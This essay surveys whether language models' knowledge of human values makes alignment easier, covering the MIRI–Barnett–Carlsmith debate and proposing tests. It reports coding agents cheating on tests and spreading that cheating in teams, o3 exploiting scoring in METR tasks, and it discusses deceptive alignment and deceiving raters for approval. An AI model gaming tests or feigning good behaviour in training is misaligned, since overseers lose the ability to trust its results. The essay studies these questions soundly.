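A model that follows a norm when working alone can stop following it when working with other agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that coding agents rarely cheated when they worked alone under a rule against cheating on tests. In teams under the same rule, cheating spread to other members after a single case was accepted. Claude Opus 5.5 was again the least prone to it.

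An imitator would behave like this, because the accepted case is an example in its context. But the spread doesn't show that the agents lacked a norm. On Bicchieri's account, norm-following is conditional, so people may stop following a norm when they see others breaking it. To distinguish imitation from conditional norm-following, a researcher could show the agents someone cheating and then being punished for it. The cheating would still encourage an imitator, but the punishment would give a norm-follower evidence that the rule is in force.

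### How large a gap can a norm survive?

People often break norms they hold, so a gap between the norms a model states and how it acts doesn't by itself show that the model lacks those norms. Few would conclude that Milgram's obedient subjects had no norm against hurting others.

Unreliable measures also make people look less consistent than they are. The observed correlation generally equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If both measures have a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.82 will appear as 0.41, the figure that Huang and colleagues found in people. The reliabilities in their study may have been higher, but when they repeated a question with the options in a different order, people gave the same answer only 69% of the time.

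How often someone breaks a rule is also a poor guide to whether the rule affects him. Suppose one man lends to his sister 6 of the 10 times she asks, and to strangers in equal need 1 time in 10. He breaks forum B's rule 40% of the time, but kinship still makes him much more likely to lend. Another man lends to everyone 9 times out of 10, so he breaks the rule only 10% of the time, although it has no effect on him.

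The same comparison would help interpret the cheating rates. GPT-6 Astra read the colleague's protein designs in 70% of runs. If it read them in nearly every run when the assignment allowed it, the norm would be preventing some breaches, though the goal of succeeding would often override it. If it also read them in 70% of runs when allowed, the norm would be encoded but would not affect this choice.

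Until someone runs that comparison, tests of reminders can partly substitute for it. Reminders substantially reduced some agents' cheating in *CheatBench*, which suggests that a stated norm has some influence on their behavior, though they may only be obeying the instruction. Reminders made almost no difference to o3 in METR's test, so the norm o3 could state about the user's intentions seems to have had little influence on its behavior in that task.

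The gap between what o3 says and what it does looks unusually large compared with how people behave on similar tasks. METR paid people for high scores on its tasks and knows of only one who exploited the scoring as the models did. People had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, but METR rarely saw this. But on questionnaires and everyday dilemmas, the measured gap was about as large in people as in models, and in both, much of it may come from how it was measured.

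People also usually gain something by breaking a norm, such as money or less work. A model that gives a stranger advice has no such incentive, so a gap between its stated norms and its advice is more likely to come from a poor measure or from a value that the model encodes without endorsing. An agent that developers have rewarded for completing tasks has learned something that can compete with its norms, so it is more plausible that it held a norm that was outweighed.

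## Does a model's knowledge of human values make alignment easier?

A model's knowledge of human values makes one part of alignment easier, because developers can now refer to those values instead of spelling them out. Alignment is the task of getting AI systems to do what their developers or users intend. For years, researchers discussed it in terms of imagined systems whose goals a programmer would write by hand. Language models changed the discussion because they learn from ordinary text what most people would call a good or bad outcome. Researchers still disagree about whether this knowledge also helps make a system act on those values.

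### The genie

Much of the early discussion came from Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky imagines a device that brings about whatever outcome its user describes. A user whose mother is in a burning building wishes for her to be far from its centre, which the device could achieve by throwing her out. Yudkowsky then adds a button for the user to press if he regrets a wish, and has the device avoid any future in which he presses it. A future in which a burning beam kills the user before he can reach the button still meets this condition.

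In a 2013 essay, "The genie knows, but doesn't care", Bensinger argued that understanding a wish is different from having the goal of fulfilling it. He was answering an objection from Richard Loosemore, a critic of such arguments, who said that an AI too confused to tell human pleasure from a permanent dopamine drip would also be too confused to be dangerous. Bensinger granted that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would understand a wish better than the person who made it. A commenter in *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* applies his distinction to the drip. The AI would know that its programmers now regard "make humans happy" as a mistake, but it would carry on because nobody had programmed it to want what its programmers wanted.

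Bensinger's main reason was that programmers have to write an early system's goals before it understands people well enough to interpret "be friendly". By the time the system has improved itself into a successor that does, that successor is already pursuing whatever the programmers wrote.

Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, reads Bensinger's essay as describing an AI that pursues the goal it was given too exactly and doesn't care about the intention behind it, although the essay's title suggests an AI that understands its instructions and ignores them. The essay supports Barnett's reading, because the disaster starts with the programmers' imperfect understanding of their own values. Bensinger also treated language as an obstacle, and thought that programming an AI to understand "be friendly" looked at least as hard as programming friendliness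 directly.

In a comment on Barnett's post, Bensinger said that some of the essay's points now seemed false or confusingly written, such as the assumption that anyone could write a powerful AI's utility function by hand. He had written the essay soon after first hearing about the subject, before he worked at MIRI. The timing has also changed, since a language model learns what people value during pretraining, before most of the training that shapes the Assistant's conduct.

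### Barnett's argument

Barnett argued that this progress should have made MIRI more optimistic:

1. Making a powerful AI safe involves two tasks. Someone has to specify a function that gives the value of any outcome, and someone has to get the AI to pursue the outcomes that the function rates highly.
2. MIRI's writers described specification as hard in its own right. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, he compared AI to Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which floods a room because Mickey's instructions leave out most of what he cares about.
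3. GPT-4 gives reasonable answers to ethical questions and usually does what its user means, even when the literal instruction says something else.
4. Developers will therefore soon be able to ask a model whether an outcome is good and get an answer about as reliable as an ordinary person's.
5. So specification was easier than MIRI had suggested.

He distinguished understanding human values from specifying them by asking whether people can use the information. An AI that merely understands human values might lie about them or stay silent, whereas people can consult a specification. His evidence shows that models can voice ordinary moral judgements on request, but he left open whether those judgements guide what the models do. He did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that MIRI had expected AI systems to misunderstand them.

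A model's answers are a usable specification of human values only if they are honest and consistent. Current models' answers to contested questions can change with the order of the options or the language of the question, so the same outcome can get two different values, which a function doesn't allow. This is less of a problem in obvious cases, since an ordinary change of format is unlikely to make a model approve of flooding a room to fill a cauldron.

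### MIRI's reply

Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict which outcomes people approve of. He thought the hard part was getting human values into its preferences, and that their complexity mattered because an unreliable method would have to install something intricate. He compared better predictions to smoother ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine. The machine would need them, but they wouldn't bring it much closer to working.

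Soares estimated that directing an AI at any chosen goal makes up at least 80% of the alignment problem. The rest includes finding a goal that stays good when a powerful system pursues it as hard as it can. He thought answers to everyday dilemmas don't provide such a goal. He also recalled predicting, in late 2021 or early 2022, that ethical questions would be no harder for language models than other questions.

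Bensinger asked what was gained by consulting a model about values when an AI could already consult a person. Another commenter answered that a person is too slow to consult at every decision and lacks the context, while a model built into the system has neither problem. This is a practical advantage, but it doesn't give the system a reason to follow the advice.

Barnett answered that his critics were rebutting a claim he had explicitly rejected. He also cited a passage, which he assumed Yudkowsky had written, about a function that takes a physical description of the universe and returns its true value. According to the passage, having such a function "probably solves the whole problem". The passage supports his view that MIRI treated specification as important. But the function it describes would have to capture human values "in all its glory", while Barnett requires only the judgement of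 an ordinary person.

Small errors in a model's knowledge of human values matter more when a system searches through many plans for the best one. Suppose a model rates plans well, except that one plan in 10,000 is harmful and gets a perfect score, which no good plan reaches. A system that considers ten plans has about a 0.1% chance of considering one of these harmful plans. A system that searches a million plans will find about a hundred of them, and because it picks the plan with the highest score, it will choose one. A model that judges values as accurately as an ordinary person may therefore be good enough for an assistant that compares a few replies to an email, but not for a system that searches possible futures for the highest-rated one.

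### Does an encoded value make an easy target?

Optimists also argue that training a network to pursue a value it already encodes takes few examples. A commenter on Barnett's post contrasted this with the older view that developers would build an AI from parts that had nothing to do with human values. If the parts already contain those values, developers only have to point the AI to them.

A model that already represents human values should need fewer examples to learn to act on them. Suppose a network encodes a million concepts, any of which could guide the Assistant. Singling one out takes log₂(1,000,000), or about 20 bits of information. If each training example ruled out half the remaining candidates, about 20 examples would be enough. A network that lacked the concept would have to learn it from the examples, which would usually take many more. Real training is much less tidy, but the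 evidence that it selects among learned personas is consistent with this explanation.

A second commenter pointed out that better knowledge also makes unwanted goals easier to reach. Suppose the intended goal takes 20 bits to single out, an unwanted one takes 15, and both fit the training examples. If training favours simpler goals, so that each extra bit halves a goal's probability, the unwanted goal is 2⁵ = 32 times as likely as the intended one. A more knowledgeable network might need 10 fewer bits for each, leaving 10 and 5, but the ratio would still be 32. Examples where the two goals call for different behaviour would help more, because they can rule out the unwanted one.

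Participants also disagreed about whether training corrects beliefs more reliably than preferences. Those who thought it does argued that an AI that reasons badly about people will probably make mistakes in other subjects too, whereas an AI that doesn't care about people can still be excellent at astrophysics. Others replied that developers choose the training signal, so they can penalise bad conduct just as they penalise bad predictions.

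That reply works for conduct the developers can see, but not for an AI that has some other goal and behaves well in training because it expects good behavior to serve that goal later. Such an AI would score as well as one with the intended goal, so developers could not tell them apart from the training signal alone. How likely training is to produce such an AI depends on how networks learn, and complexity arguments alone are not enough to determine it.

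### Early concepts and later motives

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a more qualified case in his reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. They argue that training will give powerful AI systems many strange drives that happened to produce rewarded behaviour. Carlsmith points out that models have to learn human concepts such as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty very early. He accepts that a model could understand these concepts without being motivated by them, but he thinks that having them so early makes them more likely to shape its motives.

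He contrasts this with evolution, which Yudkowsky and Soares often use as an example. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but it couldn't make that their goal directly, because until recently nobody had the concept. People who now know about it still use contraception, so understanding that arrives after motives have formed may change little. A developer training the Assistant to be honest starts with a network that already has the concept of honesty, although training may not use it.

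Carlsmith also thinks developers can aim for less than a perfect copy of human values. He wants systems that follow instructions safely and refuse to deceive people, resist being shut down or seize power. These refusals depend mainly on the kind of action the system is considering. Because the system doesn't search for the future it rates highest, it can tolerate more mistakes about what people value. He compares such a system to image classifiers, which make some errors no person would make but are still reliable enough for many uses.

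He doesn't think this makes the problem easy. A system that is trying hard to achieve something may find a harmful action that its rules don't forbid. He also thinks current methods may well produce alien motives, and that relying on smarter-than-human systems with such motives to refuse power would be extremely dangerous.

Yudkowsky and Soares are not reassured by good behaviour today, because an AI could act nicely 95% of the time for many reasons that would not lead to a good future. They make this argument in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of their book's online supplement. They also consider a superintelligence that shares every human value except a preference for novelty, and so might repeat the same "best" day forever. They don't expect this to happen, because engineers skilled enough to install all the other values could almost certainly prevent it. Their main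 worry is that developers lack this skill, not that they will omit a single value.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that the book doesn't provide the evidence its title leads readers to expect. They argue that a theory is unfalsifiable in practice if it makes predictions about future superintelligent systems but no testable ones about earlier systems. Carlsmith similarly thinks that people who treat bad behaviour in current models as evidence that alignment is hard should treat good behaviour as evidence that it is easier.

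By this rule, Claude Opus 5.5's mixed record in *CheatBench* is evidence for both sides. Yudkowsky and Soares can still reply that the record doesn't show what a much more capable system would do. If their view also predicts good behaviour in current models, that behaviour is weak evidence against it, but they then need to say what behaviour in these models would count against their view.

### Which value, and whose?

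Even if training can easily get a model to act on a value it already encodes, that value may not be the one developers want. A network learns from text what people praise, excuse and condemn, so it may encode what people approve of without separately encoding what is right. Developers can't prove the two are the same by adding more text, because facts about what people approve of don't by themselves establish what is right (the is–ought gap).

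People usually approve of behavior that follows the intended norm, but deception can also win their approval for behavior that violates it. Suppose raters read the Assistant's letters to the sister but never check whether the money arrived. A warm letter that promises $300 will please them even if the Assistant sends nothing. Soares recalled that Yudkowsky had described how an AI could test this itself, by constructing an example that only looked good to people and seeing whether they rated it highly.

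A model may also represent the intended value but base its behavior on something that usually accompanies that value, such as a formal style. Models made this kind of mistake about users in the *Deep Value Benchmark*. Developers can vary the style of the training replies to break this link, but they can only address links they have thought of.

Where groups disagree, knowing all their norms doesn't determine which one to act on. In work on pluralistic alignment, Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three ways for a model to deal with such disagreement in 2024. A model asked about the refused loan could do any of the following:

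- It could show the range of reasonable views, by explaining why some people think the brother owes his sister help and others think he doesn't.
- It could adopt a chosen view, such as forum B's, because the user or developer selected it.
- It could match a population's distribution of views, by approving of the refusal in 62% of its replies if 62% of the population approves.

Each of these requires someone to judge which views are reasonable, choose a view or pick a population, and knowledge of human values doesn't settle that decision. Models' knowledge of some groups' norms is also poor, as the study of 90 societies found.

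The choice becomes harder to avoid when the Assistant has to act. It can describe both views to the brother, but it must either make the bank transfer or not. If it acted in proportion to the population's views, it would refuse 62 of 100 sisters in identical circumstances and lend to the other 38. Few members of either forum would call that fair. Asking the brother avoids this problem, but it also adopts the norm that he should decide what happens to his money.

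Disagreement between groups matters less for preventing the catastrophes that MIRI worries about. In a passage that Barnett quotes, Yudkowsky says that by alignment he means getting a powerful AI not to kill everyone, rather than settling moral dilemmas on which fairly reasonable people disagree. Forum A and forum B agree that an AI shouldn't kill everyone, so a developer can train for that without choosing between them.

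### What each side should expect

Some of these disagreements aren't about how AI systems behave. What MIRI's members thought in 2016 is a historical question, whose norm an assistant should follow is a moral question, and whether a model "really cares" is partly a question about what those words mean. A commenter on Barnett's post asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and has none of its own. The fact that GPT-4 was trained to predict text doesn't settle that question.

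Other disagreements are factual, and researchers could test them. The expectations below follow from each side's arguments, though people on either side might qualify them.

| Test | If knowledge makes alignment easier | If it leaves the hard part untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Train a model where a norm and people's approval agree, then test it where they differ | It usually follows the norm | It usually follows approval or another substitute |
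| Give the same few examples to two models, only one of which learned the relevant concept in pretraining | The model with the concept applies the norm correctly in many more new cases | That model learns faster, but adopts a substitute about as often |
| Search widely for the outcomes that a model rates highest | People who examine them closely still think they are good | Many of them exploit mistakes in the ratings |
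| Give more capable models the same post-training | Their conduct improves along with their moral judgements | Their judgements improve, but their conduct improves mainly where developers can check it |

The second test most directly checks the claim that a model can easily be trained to follow values it already represents. It should measure how often each model adopts a substitute for the intended norm as well as how quickly it learns, since both sides can accept that a model needs fewer examples to learn a familiar concept. None of the tests would show what happens when a system can outwit its overseers. But if models kept following the intended norm as they became more capable, including where nobody could check, the pessimists should become less confident.

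Both sides have made more specific predictions. In 2023 Barnett offered to bet that AI systems would soon distinguish good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as people do, though a win would mainly show what the systems know. Soares predicted that models trained only on text from before about 1990 would not come up with certain ideas about what superintelligent machines should do, such as pursuing what people would want on reflection. He admitted that this prediction was only loosely related to the ability in dispute, and it tests models' originality more than their behavior.

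Another commenter, who agreed with MIRI that predicting human preferences was never the hard part, gave a criterion based on a model's conduct. He would become more optimistic if developers could make a model that users couldn't talk out of its restrictions, without separate input or output filters. He thought current models already care about people's preferences to some extent, but not robustly enough to rely on in more powerful systems.
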